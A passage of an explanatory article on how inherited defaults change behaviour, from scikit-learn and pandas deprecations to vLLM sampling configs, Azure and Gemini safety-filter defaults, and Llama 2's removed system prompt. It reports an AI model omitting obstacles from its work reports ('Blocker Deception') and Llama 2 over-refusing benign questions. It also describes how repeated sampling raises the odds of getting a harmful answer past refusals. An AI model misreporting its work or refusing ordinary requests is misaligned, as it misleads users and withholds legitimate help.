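GitHub also uses dated versions, and supports each one for at least 24 months after the next appears. Requests without a version header get the 28 November 2022 version, regardless of when the customer started using the API. GitHub's published list of breaking changes includes removing a parameter and making an optional one required, but doesn't mention changing an optional parameter's default. Semantic versioning doesn't mention this either.

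Keeping old behaviour available takes work. *How should Stripe deprecate APIs?*, an account of the company's strategy from about 2016, describes a single up-to-date implementation with a series of translations that convert its responses into the format of each older version. Anyone who changed the service also had to write the translation and get the change approved by a review group. Forcing customers to alter their code also required the chief executive's approval.

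Stripe accepted this burden because it expected stability to bring in money. A customer who has to rewrite working code may take the opportunity to switch to a competitor, and Stripe's own modelling showed a significant effect on long-term revenue. Go's developers have a smaller burden of the same kind, since they write and document a switch for each risky change and then maintain two behaviours for years. Cox still preferred this to supporting old releases of Go for longer, which he expected to take significantly more work.

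### What users can do themselves

A programmer who doesn't want to depend on the maintainers can fix the library's version. A lock file records the exact version of every library in a program, including those that other libraries bring in. Anyone who installs the program from that file gets the same versions, and so the same defaults. Few data scientists seem to do this, since most public notebooks come without even a list of their libraries.

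A lock file only postpones the change. It also delays bug fixes and security fixes, and the longer a project keeps the same versions, the more likely its eventual upgrade is to skip the releases that contained the warnings. With a two-release cycle like scikit-learn's, a programmer must run at least every second release to see every warning. With pandas, a programmer only needs to run the last minor release before each major one, because that release shows the warnings about the coming changes.

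During such an upgrade, the programmer can tell Python to treat warnings as errors:

```
python -W error::FutureWarning my_program.py
```

If a programmer sets a type of warning to raise an error, the program stops at the first call that relies on a default due to change, provided the maintainers used that type of warning and the run reaches the call. The pandas library labels its warnings by the major version that will make the change, so programmers can deal with the nearest changes first.

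Writing out the arguments protects a program even if nobody reads a warning, but a call to SVC with all fourteen arguments is tedious to write and hard to read. Writing them out also keeps the bad defaults along with the good ones. If the newsgroups script had set `gamma="auto"`, its accuracy would probably have stayed near 0.05 after the upgrade.

A code checker, which examines a program's text without running it, can help users choose which arguments to set. SonarSource, which makes such tools, has a rule for scikit-learn that flags calls that leave certain important settings unset. The company explains that results may differ between library versions and that the default may not suit the problem. The rule covers 21 of scikit-learn's components. For SVC, it checks for `C`, `kernel` and `gamma`, three of the fourteen arguments. It would have flagged the newsgroups script.

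The rule is much less useful as a general defence against changed defaults. It covers three of the ten scikit-learn changes that exposed the most calls in the study by Montandon and colleagues. Two of those are the harmless `max_features` changes, so only the third, gamma, could alter a result. The rule leaves out `LogisticRegression`, another popular classifier, in which two changed defaults account for 69,613 vulnerable calls, more than a fifth of scikit-learn's total.

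## Which settings do AI deployers inherit, and how much do those settings affect safety?

When a program calls SVC, scikit-learn fills in every missing argument from one place, the function's own code. A request to an AI model passes through several pieces of software, and each can fill in settings that the deployer left out. Different organisations maintain these pieces and update them at different times.

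Suppose a deployer runs a website that answers questions about medicines. A visitor types a question, and the website's program sends this simplified request:

```python
ask(model="assistant-latest", message="Can I take ibuprofen with aspirin?")
```

If a deployer's request contains only a model name and a user's question, defaults set by other people determine how randomly the model chooses its words, what instructions it follows and which answers a safety filter blocks.

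### The layers between a request and an answer

The request starts in a client library, which turns the function call into a message to the provider's servers. The library can add values of its own, as Stripe's Python library does with the API version. Because the library runs on the deployer's computer, the deployer can read its code and pass different values.

Many deployers also use an agent framework, which lets a model work through a task in several steps, using tools such as web search. The framework's developers usually write instructions for the model and choose which tools it gets. They may also choose how much the model reasons before it acts, as Anthropic does with the default effort level in its coding agent, Claude Code.

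The name `assistant-latest` is an alias, so the provider decides which snapshot handles a request. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reports that DeepSeek kept the name `deepseek-chat` available from May 2024 while moving it through several versions of its model. Google's cloud service points each auto-updated alias at the latest stable version of its Gemini model. Only two of the nine providers in the study publish a central list of the snapshots their aliases currently point to.

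Serving software then loads the model and generates the answer. If a provider hosts the model, the provider runs this software. Deployers who run an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download, choose the serving software themselves. Open-weight models often come with a configuration file, `generation_config.json`, in which the model's developers recommend sampling parameters.

Before the visitor's question, the model usually receives a system prompt, a text that describes its role and limits. The deployer can write one, and the agent framework or the provider may add more. If nobody writes one, the model's chat template may still insert some text. (A chat template is a short script, supplied with the model, that arranges the messages into a single text for the model to continue.)

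A safety filter may check the question before it reaches the model and the answer before it reaches the deployer. The model also has its own tendency to answer or decline, which comes from training.

| Layer | Who sets the default | Can the deployer see it? | Can the deployer override it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client library | The library's developers | Yes, in the installed code | Yes |
| Agent framework | The framework's developers | If the code is open | Usually in part |
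| Model alias | The provider | Sometimes | Yes, if the provider offers snapshots |
| Serving software | Its developers and whoever runs it | If the deployer runs it | For settings that a request can include |
| Configuration file | The model's developers | For open-weight models | Yes, with a few exceptions |
| System prompt | The deployer, the framework and the provider | The deployer's own part | The deployer's own part |
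| Safety filter | The provider | Often, in the documentation | Within the provider's limits |
| Trained behaviour | The model's developers | Only by testing the model | Partly, through instructions |

Deployers who use a hosted model see the least of the settings they inherit. According to Abraham and Bucknall, outsiders can't inspect the system prompts and classifiers that providers use in production. None of the nine providers discloses in its responses how it routed a request. So a deployer who notices that the answers have changed may not be able to tell which layer caused the change.

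### How vLLM began to use the models' own settings

The popular serving program vLLM is open source, so its users could trace a symptom to the changed default that caused it. In early versions, vLLM ignored a model's configuration file unless the user requested it. This kept "the behavior consistent with the previous version", according to a comment in vLLM's example program *Offline Inference With Default Generation Config*. In version 0.8.0, released in March 2025, the developers reversed the default. They announced this in one line under "Breaking Changes" in the release notes, next to a change to the random seed's default.

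The change affects how a model picks each token (a word or part of a word). The model gives every possible next token a score z, and the temperature T determines how the scores become probabilities:

p<sub>i</sub> = exp(z<sub>i</sub> / T) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(z<sub>j</sub> / T)

If three candidate tokens have scores of 5, 3 and 1, their probabilities are about 87%, 12% and 2% at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 10, they are about 40%, 33% and 27%, so the choice is much more random. Two other sampling parameters can remove candidates. Top-k keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest group of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. If top-k is 1, the temperature makes no difference, because only the most probable token is left and temperature doesn't change which token that is.

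SorenNumind (2025), in *[Bug]: Temperature is ignored in vLLM 0.8.0/0.8.1* reported this symptom. The user had sent ten random letters and digits to Qwen2.5-VL, an open-weight model from Alibaba, at a temperature of 10. Up to vLLM 0.7, the model produced random text until it reached the length limit, as expected at such a high temperature. In the new version, it replied that the string didn't appear to be a meaningful word or phrase, whatever the temperature.

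One of vLLM's developers tried the same thing with a Llama model and with a text-only Qwen model, and saw no problem with either. A day after the report, another developer found the cause in Qwen2.5-VL's configuration file, which set top-p to 0.001 and top-k to 1:

| Setting | In the request | In the model's file | Value used up to 0.7 | Value used in 0.8.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 10 | Overruled by the request | 10 | 10 |
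| Top-p | Not set | 0.001 | Off | 0.001 |
| Top-k | Not set | 1 | Off | 1 |

The server used the temperature that the caller had set, but it had no effect because of two other settings that the caller had left out. Settings also interact in a call to SVC, where the best gamma depends on C, but on the server the second value came from a different organisation.

The developers closed the report on 21 March 2025 as "not a bug in particular but a default behavior change". The user confirmed that starting the server with the option `--generation-config vllm` restored the old behaviour.

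In its current reference, vLLM also describes an option, `--override-generation-config`, for setting defaults when the server starts. The server looks for each sampling parameter in this order and uses the first value it finds:

1. the request
2. the values that the server's operator set at launch
3. the model's configuration file
4. vLLM's built-in default

The option that SorenNumind used removes the third step. Modular, which makes another serving framework, documents a similar order, with the user's values first, the model's file second and the software's own defaults last. Answer length is an exception in vLLM. If the model's file contains a maximum number of new tokens, the server applies that limit to every request, even if the caller asks for a longer answer.

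A model's developers can also edit the file after releasing the model. In *Update generation_config.json*, RaushanTurganbay proposed new defaults for a model Meta had already published, and Meta accepted them. vLLM uses the default version of a model's repository unless the operator specifies a revision. A server could therefore use different sampling parameters after a restart, even if neither the deployer's program nor vLLM had changed.

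The settings a deployer inherits also depend on how a program calls vLLM. A Python program can load a model directly, without a server, through a class called `LLM`. A developer explained in the discussion of SorenNumind's report that passing any sampling parameters this way replaces all the values from the model's file, including those for settings the caller didn't mention. Another developer loaded Qwen2.5-VL through `LLM`, set the temperature to 10, and got gibberish in several alphabets, whereas the same model set to the same temperature produced a polite sentence through the server.

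After the developers closed the report, Wang's *[Misc][Doc] Add note regarding loading generation_config by default* added notes to the documentation and a log warning that vLLM displays once if a model's file has replaced vLLM's defaults. In scikit-learn's deprecation cycle, such a warning would have come before the change. The log also reaches only the people who run the server, so developers whose programs send requests to somebody else's server will never see it.

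### Thresholds and refusals

A safety filter's threshold is itself a safety setting, unlike sampling parameters, which affect safety indirectly. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its cloud service, Azure, and turns on filters for all of them except Whisper, which transcribes speech. The filters are Microsoft's own classifiers, separate from the model. They rate each prompt and answer as safe, low, medium or high in four categories, which are hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. According to Microsoft's description of its default policies, the default threshold in every category is medium, so the filters block text rated medium or high.

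Microsoft's definition of low-level self-harm content includes messages from people who describe their own experiences and seek professional help. These messages reach the model at the current default threshold. If Microsoft tightened this threshold to low, the filter would block them, even at a counselling service that had never changed the setting. Loosening the violence threshold to high would let through medium-level content, which includes requests for instructions on how to hurt someone.

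The two changes would also affect the deployer's program differently. When the filter blocks a prompt, Azure returns an error with the code `content_filter`. When it blocks an answer, Azure gives the same code as the reason the answer ended. A program can count these codes, so a tightened threshold leaves evidence. Loosening the threshold makes the codes rarer and lets through some answers that would have been blocked before, but the change is silent because nothing fails.

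Deployers usually can't set a threshold for refusals, which come from the model's training. A refusal is often an ordinary sentence, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that," and a program receives it like any other answer. To count refusals, the deployer has to search the text for typical phrases or have another model classify the answers.

Some providers publish the default behaviour they intend for their models, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec and Anthropic does in its constitution for Claude. A deployer may adjust some of these defaults through the system prompt. However, a model may follow the published rules imperfectly, and a newly trained version can refuse different requests even when the rules haven't changed.

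It can be hard to tell whether a content filter blocked a request or the model itself refused it. In *Azure OpenAI*, a question on Microsoft's support forum, Yoshioka (2025) reported that GPT-4.1 answered a message containing only the word "dorayaki", a Japanese sweet, in one common spelling. When the word was spelled another way, the model replied, "I'm sorry, but I cannot assist with that request." Yoshioka had already turned off all the content filters. A Microsoft forum moderator replied that the cause was probably the model's own refusal behaviour, which is independent of the filters that customers can configure.

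The moderator suggested putting the word in a longer sentence or adding an instruction such as "You are a helpful assistant." Yoshioka had left the system prompt empty, which may have contributed to the refusal. But this explanation doesn't fully fit, because Azure marked the response as "incomplete", and a model that declines a request normally finishes its sentence. Another safeguard that customers can't configure might have interrupted the answer. In either case, Yoshioka got the refusal after turning off every filter that Azure exposed.

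### One model, several routes

A deployer can often reach the same model by more than one route, and each route has its own defaults. OpenAI's models come with Microsoft's filters on Azure and with OpenAI's chosen safeguards when bought directly from OpenAI. Google sets another default for the filters on Gemini. Switching routes can therefore change a safety setting even if the deployer keeps the same model and prompts.

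The deployer may also need permission to restore the old behaviour. Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure AI Foundry* includes an application form for customers who want modified filters. In April 2026, a Microsoft moderator wrote on the support forum that Microsoft gave this access only to enterprise customers whose purpose it had approved.

Mujtaba (2026) reports in *Azure OpenAI returns "I cannot assist" despite content filters* that GPT-5.4-mini refused harmless requests in an appointment-booking service and a job portal, even with the violence and self-harm filters set to block only high-severity content. The moderator who replied had the impression that the GPT-5.4 models were more restrictive than GPT-5.1 and 5.2, and recommended trying the older ones. Another forum member wrote that the refusals stopped when Mujtaba moved the model from one of Microsoft's data-centre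 regions in the eastern United States to another.

That forum member guessed that Microsoft might have been rolling out a safety update region by region, or that an overloaded server had returned a refusal instead of an error. Nobody established the cause, and one customer's experience is weak evidence. But if the account is accurate, even the region where a deployer hosts a model can affect how often it refuses.

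An agent framework can make a model's behaviour safer by adding instructions. In two of OpenAI's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, was more likely than its predecessor to fail to mention obstacles that had blocked its work, such as a missing file. A user who doesn't hear about the missing file may believe that the task is finished. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses the problem in a section titled "Blocker Deception".

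OpenAI reports in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that it added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, that substantially reduce these omissions. Codex users inherit the improvement, but a deployer who builds a different agent on the same model would have to know about the problem and write similar instructions. If OpenAI later removed or rewrote the instructions, the omissions could return for Codex users even if the model stayed the same.

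The same question came up in a dispute over Claude's answers about voting. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a study of seven AI services. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that the researchers had analysed 151,872 answers by late October. In the October data, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated. *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarises a report by the US broadcaster NPR, states that Claude's were wrong about one time in three and ChatGPT's about one time in ten.

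The NPR report *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) includes Anthropic's response that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive in the part of the test that used the company's developer interface. The nonprofit replied that it had obtained comparable results on the web interface, which would mean that the safeguards made little difference to these questions. If Anthropic is right, a voting-information service built on Claude would lack protections that visitors to Anthropic's own website receive. A published comparison of answers to the same questions, asked through both interfaces on the same days, could settle the disagreement.

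In 2024, journalists and researchers tested several models on election questions. Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises* reports that two companies attributed the missing safeguards to the use of developer interfaces. Anthropic said its election safeguards would come to the Claude chatbot first and that it hoped to improve the developer version later. Fortune (2024) reported that a Meta spokesman called the results "meaningless" because the test didn't match what a person using a chatbot would experience. He pointed developers to a guide on responsible use but wasn't sure whether it covered elections. Deployers who assumed they had inherited the chatbot's safeguards would have been mistaken.

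### How much do sampling parameters affect refusals?

Earlier research on attacks found that sampling parameters can affect whether a model refuses a harmful request. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured this effect on harmful requests with no special attack text. The experiment gave 876 requests from two standard collections to four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Each model answered every request 20 times, once for each combination of four temperatures and five random seeds (starting values for the random choices), which gave 70,080 answers in total.

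Claude 3.5 Haiku then sorted the answers into refusals, partial compliance (limited help with warnings) and full compliance. On average across the four models, the answers to 24.9% of requests received more than one label over the 20 runs. The share ranged from 18.4% for Gemma to 27.7% for Qwen 3.

These figures combine the effects of temperature and chance. To separate them, Larsen also counted the requests whose label changed between the five seeds at a single temperature:

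| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% | 7.8% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% | 13.9% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% | 16.8% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% | 19.4% |

On average, the models' decisions were about two and a half times as likely to vary at a temperature of 1 as at 0. But a higher temperature did not make the models more compliant overall, and the share of full compliance was lowest (3.0%) at a temperature of 1. Larsen suggests that very random answers may be too incoherent to help anyone, which would make the low figure a poor sign of safety.

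A default temperature that rises from 0 to 1 would therefore mainly make such a model less predictable. This matters if users can try again. Suppose the model complies with a certain request 5% of the time, and each attempt is independent. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.05)<sup>n</sup>

which is 23% for five attempts and 64% for twenty. At a temperature of 0, repeating the request would mostly produce the same refusal.

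Larsen found at least one fully compliant answer in 454 of the 3,504 combinations of request and model, about 13%. In these cases, the median number of attempts a user would need to get one was two. Larsen takes this as a sign that attackers can exploit instability even where a model usually refuses. But an expected two attempts means that the model complies about half the time, so in many of these cases it wasn't usually refusing.

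Stability varied widely by type of request. Larsen called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 answers had the same label. Of the 112 requests for copyrighted material, 89% were unstable, while none of the 15 requests about self-harm were. Much of the instability therefore came from requests where it is debatable whether an answer would do harm. Larsen sorted the requests by keyword, so the topic boundaries are rough.

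The numbers also depend on what counts as a changed decision, because many answers moved between refusal and partial compliance. Across the 20 runs, 11.4% of requests changed label if partial compliance counts as refusal, and 17.8% did if it counts as compliance. A second judge, Llama 3.1 70B, labelled the answers of two of the models and agreed with Claude on 89.1% of them. When Larsen kept only the answers on which both judges agreed, the share of requests with a changed label fell from 26.8% to 17.5%.

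Temperature also affects how much a deployer can learn from a test. At a temperature of 0, a single answer from Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority of its five answers 98.7% of the time, compared with 90.3% at a temperature of 1. If a deployer asks each test question once and the default temperature rises between two rounds of testing, some results will change by chance. The deployer may mistake these differences for the effects of a change in the model's training.

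A temperature of 0 doesn't make the output fully repeatable. Llama gave the same answer all five times for 73.4% of the requests, and Qwen 2.5 did so for only 17.6%. Larsen attributes this to tiny rounding differences in the graphics processors, which can add up and change which word the model chooses.

The four models are small and no longer recent, and Larsen notes that larger or closed models may behave differently. The study also fixed some settings that deployers inherit. Larsen used vLLM with top-p and top-k turned off, so the problem with Qwen2.5-VL could not have occurred. The requests had no system prompt, although most products have one. One line of instructions might have changed many borderline decisions.

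Qwen 3 reasons before it answers unless the caller turns reasoning off. Larsen kept each model's default chat template and limited every response to 512 tokens, so some of Qwen 3's responses may have ended before it reached a decision. Its results are therefore hard to compare with those of the other three models, and they don't show how more or less reasoning would affect refusals.

An inherited default also affected Larsen's measurements. The code didn't set a temperature for the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, so it ran at the Anthropic interface's default of 1.0. At a temperature of 0, Qwen 2.5 gave five identical answers to each of 154 requests, but Claude labelled the identical answers inconsistently for nine of those requests. At least nine of the 81 changed decisions that Larsen counted for Qwen 2.5 at that temperature therefore came from the judge. Larsen thinks the judge's temperature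 probably contributed to the inconsistent labels.

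## Have AI providers changed safety defaults for deployers who changed nothing?

In 2024, Google turned off Gemini's adjustable safety filters by default for new versions of the models, then pointed existing model names at those versions. A deployer who used one of those names and had never set a threshold lost the filters without editing any code. In 2023, Meta loosened a different kind of safety default by removing the system prompt that came with Llama 2, an open-weight model.

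The Gemini change is easier to reconstruct because Google's own pages give the default before and after the change, and the dates when the names moved.

### The default before September 2024

In July 2024, the Gemini API (the interface that developers' programs use to send requests to the models) had four adjustable filters, for harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content and dangerous content. According to Google's safety page from that month, the filters rated the probability that a prompt or answer was unsafe as negligible, low, medium or high. Developers could set a blocking threshold for each category in each request. If they set none, the filters blocked anything rated medium or high, a threshold Google called "Block some".

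The rating measures how likely a text is to be unsafe, not how much harm it could do. In Google's example, "The robot punched me" might get a higher rating than "The robot slashed me up", although the second sounds more violent. The default could therefore block harmless text that resembled abuse and let through seriously harmful text that the classifier was unsure about.

A program from that time could be as short as this:

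```python
model = genai.GenerativeModel("gemini-1.5-flash")
answer = model.generate_content(message)
```

The program names a model and passes on a user's message. It contains no threshold, so Google's default applies.

### How the new default reached old programs

On 24 September 2024, Google released two model snapshots, `gemini-1.5-pro-002` and `gemini-1.5-flash-002`. Google announced that for these models "the filters will not be applied by default" (Kilpatrick and Basu Mallick, 2024, *Updated production-ready Gemini models, reduced 1.5 Pro pricing, increased rate limits*). The older snapshots, whose names end in `-001`, kept "Block some" as the default.

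Google also moved its aliases to the new snapshots, so the new default applied even to some deployers who hadn't chosen a new snapshot. Google's changelog for the Gemini API shows that `gemini-1.5-pro-latest` and `gemini-1.5-flash-latest` switched to the new snapshots on the same day. The plain name `gemini-1.5-flash` followed on 21 November.

The table shows which ratings the adjustable filters blocked for four programs that used the Flash model:

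| Model name in the program | Threshold in the program | Before 24 September 2024 | From 24 September | From 21 November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `gemini-1.5-flash-001` | None | Medium and high | Medium and high | Medium and high |
| `gemini-1.5-flash-latest` | None | Medium and high | Nothing | Nothing |
| `gemini-1.5-flash` | None | Medium and high | Medium and high | Nothing |
| `gemini-1.5-flash` | "Block some" | Medium and high | Medium and high | Medium and high |

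The two-line program above is in the third row. The program in the last row kept its threshold, but the ratings may have shifted, as one user reported on Google Cloud's community forum.

In Go, a programmer can move to a newer version of the language and keep the older version's defaults. Gemini callers could keep an older filter default only by setting the thresholds themselves, because the snapshot determined both the model and its filter default. According to Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters*, the adjustable filters aren't versioned separately, and Google doesn't update them for a model after releasing it. This protects deployers who name a fixed snapshot, but those who use an alias can get a new filter and a new default when the alias switches to a new model.

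The changelog doesn't record a move for the plain name `gemini-1.5-pro`, so it is unclear which default its callers got, or when.

Callers of the `-latest` names had almost no warning. Simon Willison, a developer who writes about language models, wrote on his blog that these names would move "in the next few days", while the changelog dates the move to the day of the announcement. Either way, the notice was much shorter than the two releases scikit-learn's rules require. But anyone who chooses a name ending in "latest" has some reason to expect changes.

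The plain name contains no such hint. Google moved it 58 days after announcing the new filter default, which might have been enough time to add a threshold. But the changelog didn't announce the move in advance, so a deployer who read about the new default in September could reasonably have concluded that it didn't apply to them.

The plain name may also have switched to the 002 snapshot earlier than the changelog indicates. On Google's developer forum, a developer reported that the same prompts had produced different output since 16 November, five days before the date in the changelog. The developer's tests suggested that the new output came from 002. Someone replied that Google's documentation still listed 001 as the model behind the name. This is one person's observation, and it concerns the answers in general rather than the filters, but a gradual switch over several days would explain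 it.

### What Google's documentation told deployers

The announcement lists "Updated default filter settings" among its main points and explains the change in a short paragraph after sections on prices and speed. A deployer who read the whole announcement would have found it.

The changelog was less help, because its entry for 24 September omits that the existing filters were now off by default. It covers the new snapshots, the moved aliases, two new sampling parameters and a new filter for election-related queries. The entry for 21 November includes a warning that the new Flash snapshot lowers any top-k value above 40 to 40, but nothing about the filters. A deployer who relied on the changelog would have learned about this small sampling change but missed the change to a safety setting. Both entries are the same in a copy of Google's *Release notes* that ends in April 2025, so the information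 was already missing then.

Google eventually added the new default to its safety page but left the old one in place. In an April 2025 copy of *Safety settings*, one paragraph states that the filters by default block content with a medium or higher probability of being unsafe. Another paragraph, below the table of thresholds, gives the default as "Block none" for the two 002 snapshots and all newer stable models, and "Block some" for every other model. Both paragraphs were still there in November 2025, more than a year after the change, so someone who read only the first would have believed that the filters were on.

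Google Cloud, which offers the same models to larger customers, had a similar problem as recently as July 2026. Its page gives "off" as the default from Gemini 2.5 Flash onwards, but a list of thresholds further down, in the instructions for sending requests without a client library, marks "block medium and above" as the default.

A deployer who wants to know the current default has few places to look other than the safety page. When NeonByteNomad asked on Google's forum what the default safety settings were, the reply was a link to that page.

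### Was the new default a reasonable choice?

Google said in 2024 that it made the change to let developers "determine the configuration best suited for their use case". Willison's *Updated production-ready Gemini models* called it "a welcome change".

However, developers could already set each threshold in every request, including to "Block none". The new default therefore changed results only for those who did not choose a threshold.

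There is still a good case for having the filters off by default. A filter that works from probabilities will sometimes block legitimate text, such as the video game dialogue that Google mentions as a reason to allow more content. A developer who doesn't know about the filters then gets an empty answer and has to work out why. If the filters start out off, only developers who want them have to learn about them, and someone building a product for children, for example, is likely to look for such a setting.

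This argument works better for new products than for existing ones. A deployer who picked the 002 snapshot in October 2024 could read about its filters before launching. A deployer whose product was already running had tested it with the filters on, and may have decided it needed no other moderation. Leaving the threshold unset was reasonable at the time, since Google's page described the default as suitable for most uses and advised developers to change it only if their application consistently required it.

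Google gave a second reason in the October 2026 version of *Safety settings*, which says the additional filters are off by default "due to the model's inherent safety". Google again advises developers to leave the default alone in most cases, although the default is now the opposite of what it was in July 2024.

Training may well have made the filters less necessary. A model that reads a whole conversation can tell a threat from a line in a play more reliably than a simple classifier can. But neither the 2024 announcement nor the current page includes figures on how many harmful answers the filters caught, or how many of those the newer models would have declined to give anyway.

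Google's guidance on its other routes is also more cautious. *Safety and content filters* warns that Gemini models can still produce harmful responses, especially when someone explicitly asks for them, and suggests configuring the filters to reduce this risk. *Understand and configure safety settings*, Google's guide for developers who build apps with its Firebase service, contains nearly the same warning. The two positions can both be true, since a model can be safe enough for most products and still need a filter in some. But deployers of the same model could make different decisions depending on which page they read.

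Some filtering remained after the change, because every Gemini model has built-in protections that deployers can't adjust. The 2024 safety page gives content that endangers children as an example of what these always block, and the Firebase guide adds cyberattacks and dangerous weapons. Some deployers lost a second layer of filtering, which covered more ordinary abuse such as harassment and hate speech.

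### How many deployers did it affect?

Google's documents imply that some deployers lost filtering without editing their code. There appears to be no public count of these deployers and no measurement of any resulting harm.

The evidence is therefore similar to what Montandon and colleagues found for scikit-learn. It shows that certain programs were exposed to a changed default, but not that their results changed. For a Gemini product to give a harmful answer because of the new default, several things had to be true:

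- The program used an alias that moved.
- It left at least one threshold unset.
- Its users sent messages, or the model produced answers, that the old filter would have blocked.
- The model did not decline those requests by itself.
- The deployer had no other filter.

Suppose a product receives 10,000 messages a day and the old filters blocked 50 of them. If the new model declines 40 of those 50 by itself, ten more answers get through each day. Some of those ten would be answers the filters should never have blocked, but the rest might be harmful, and the deployer would see only that the number of blocked messages had fallen to zero. These figures are invented, and nobody outside Google has the real ones.

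Google could find out who relied on the defaults more easily than a library's maintainers could, because it received every request on its own servers. It could have counted the requests that named an alias and omitted the thresholds, and written to the customers who sent them. It isn't known whether Google did so.

Google shut down `gemini-1.5-pro` and `gemini-1.5-flash` in September 2025, so outsiders can no longer send the same messages to the old and new snapshots and compare which ones the filters stop.

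### Did it happen again with later Gemini models?

There may have been a second case in 2025, but the evidence for it is weaker. On 26 June 2025, Google began redirecting requests for two preview versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro to the stable model, `gemini-2.5-pro`. The previews had dates in their names, which made them look like fixed snapshots. Google had announced the redirect of the later one, `gemini-2.5-pro-preview-05-06`, in its changelog three weeks in advance.

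In both April and November of that year, Google's safety page listed the default as "Block none" for newer stable models and "Block some" for others. If the previews counted as "others", a deployer who had named a dated version and left the thresholds unset lost the filters on 26 June. But Google's current page lists the default as "off" for Gemini 2.5 and later models, with no exception for previews, so the filters may already have been off for the previews, in which case nothing changed. Testing both models before the redirect would have shown which page was right.

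Another possible change is between "Block none" and "off", neither of which blocks anything. With "Block none", the API still returns ratings for each answer, so the deployer's program can decide what to do with one that has a high probability of being hateful. With "off", the API returns no ratings. The Firebase guide recommends "Block none" for deployers who run their own moderation.

Google's safety page listed "Block none" as the default for newer stable models in November 2025 and "off" in October 2026. It isn't clear whether Google changed how running models behaved or only corrected the page. If the default did change, a deployer who had left the thresholds unset and built a system that relies on the safety ratings would lose those ratings.

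Some more recent redirects probably left the filters unchanged. Since 8 October 2026, Google has sent requests for `gemini-3.7-flash` to `gemini-3.8-flash`, and requests for `gemini-3.5-flash` to `gemini-3.6-flash`. The adjustable filters are off by default for all four models. The newer models may still differ from the older ones in which requests they refuse.

Such changes can also reach deployers of other companies' models. DeepSeek's `deepseek-chat` is one example, and Abraham and Bucknall note that Anthropic's aliases "update over time", according to the company's documentation. These records show that the model behind a name changed, but not whether its safety behaviour became looser or stricter, so they are not evidence of a changed safety default in the way Google's announcement is.

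### Llama 2's default system prompt

Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023 with example code that supplied a system prompt if a developer using the chat version didn't write one. Replicate's *A guide to prompting Llama 2* (2023), published by a company that runs open models for its customers, reproduces this default. The prompt begins "You are a helpful, respectful and honest assistant" and forbids harmful, unethical, toxic or illegal content, among other things. It also tells the model to explain what is wrong with any question that doesn't make sense, instead of giving an incorrect answer.

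Llama 2's default prompt made the model refuse too much. Replicate's guide gives the example of asking the largest Llama 2 chat model how many vowels there are in each colour of the rainbow. With the default prompt, the model replied that none of the colours had vowels and that it couldn't answer because the question made no sense. With the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", it went through the colours one by one, though it still miscounted, finding an "oa" in "violet". The guide advises readers to remove the default prompt.

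Meta removed the default system prompt from its *Llama 2* code after complaints about false refusals, in which the model declines a question that it should answer. The notes to the code list the prompt's "overly broad instructions to be cautious" as a possible cause. Meta kept the prompt as an example for developers who wanted to experiment with it. Its later documentation, *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, describes the system prompt for Llama 2 as optional.

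This change loosened the default because developers who had written no system prompt stopped sending the model an instruction to avoid harmful content. The model kept the refusals it had learned in training, and in its notes Meta also pointed developers to separate classifiers that can filter prompts and answers. Meta wrote that it had based the decision on "evaluation and analysis", but the notes contain no figures, and one question about vowels isn't enough to show how many false refusals the change prevented or whether the model also complied with more harmful requests.

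As with a library update, a program kept the old prompt until its developer fetched the new version of Meta's code. Developers also had the prompt's text on their own computers, so anyone who wanted to keep it could copy it into their program and pass it explicitly, without asking Meta.

Many developers ran Llama 2 through third-party software that had its own copy of the default safety prompt. Transformers, a widely used library from Hugging Face, has a setting that adds this prompt when the developer supplies none, but the setting is now off by default. The library also used to provide default chat templates for models that came without one. When Hugging Face withdrew these, its staff added templates directly to the models' files. *Add chat template now that we're deprecating default templates*, by Rocketknight1, did this for one model. The new template still contains the opening of the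 old safety prompt, but never adds it because the condition for doing so is that "false" equals "true".

The default prompt a developer inherited could therefore depend on the version of Meta's code, the version of Transformers, or a template in the model's own files. A developer who updated only one of these might have lost the safety prompt at a different time from others running the same model, even though Meta made a single decision.

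Chat templates can also add instructions. In *new tokenizer contains the cutoff date and today date by default*, yuchenlin reported that after an update to the files of one of Meta's Llama 3.1 models, the template inserted a system message with the model's knowledge cutoff date and the current date. This message isn't a safety setting, but developers inherited it in the same way. The user complained that "implicitly introducing a prefix is causing us massive headaches".

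For Llama 4, Meta offered a prompt with roughly the opposite purpose to the one it had removed. *Suggested System Prompt*, a copy of Meta's guidance, recommends the prompt to reduce false refusals and "preachy" language, and tells developers to adapt it to their needs. Because the prompt is not a default, it affects only developers who paste it into their programs, and their copies stay the same if Meta later rewrites its advice.

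## Can a deployer prevent or detect an inherited change?

Developers who pasted Meta's suggested Llama 4 prompt into their own programs had pinned it. Pinning means fixing a version or a setting explicitly instead of accepting the current default, much as a lock file fixes the version of a library. For a chatbot on a bicycle shop's website, a carefully pinned call to Gemini might have looked like this in mid-2024:

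```python
model = genai.GenerativeModel(
    "gemini-1.5-flash-001",
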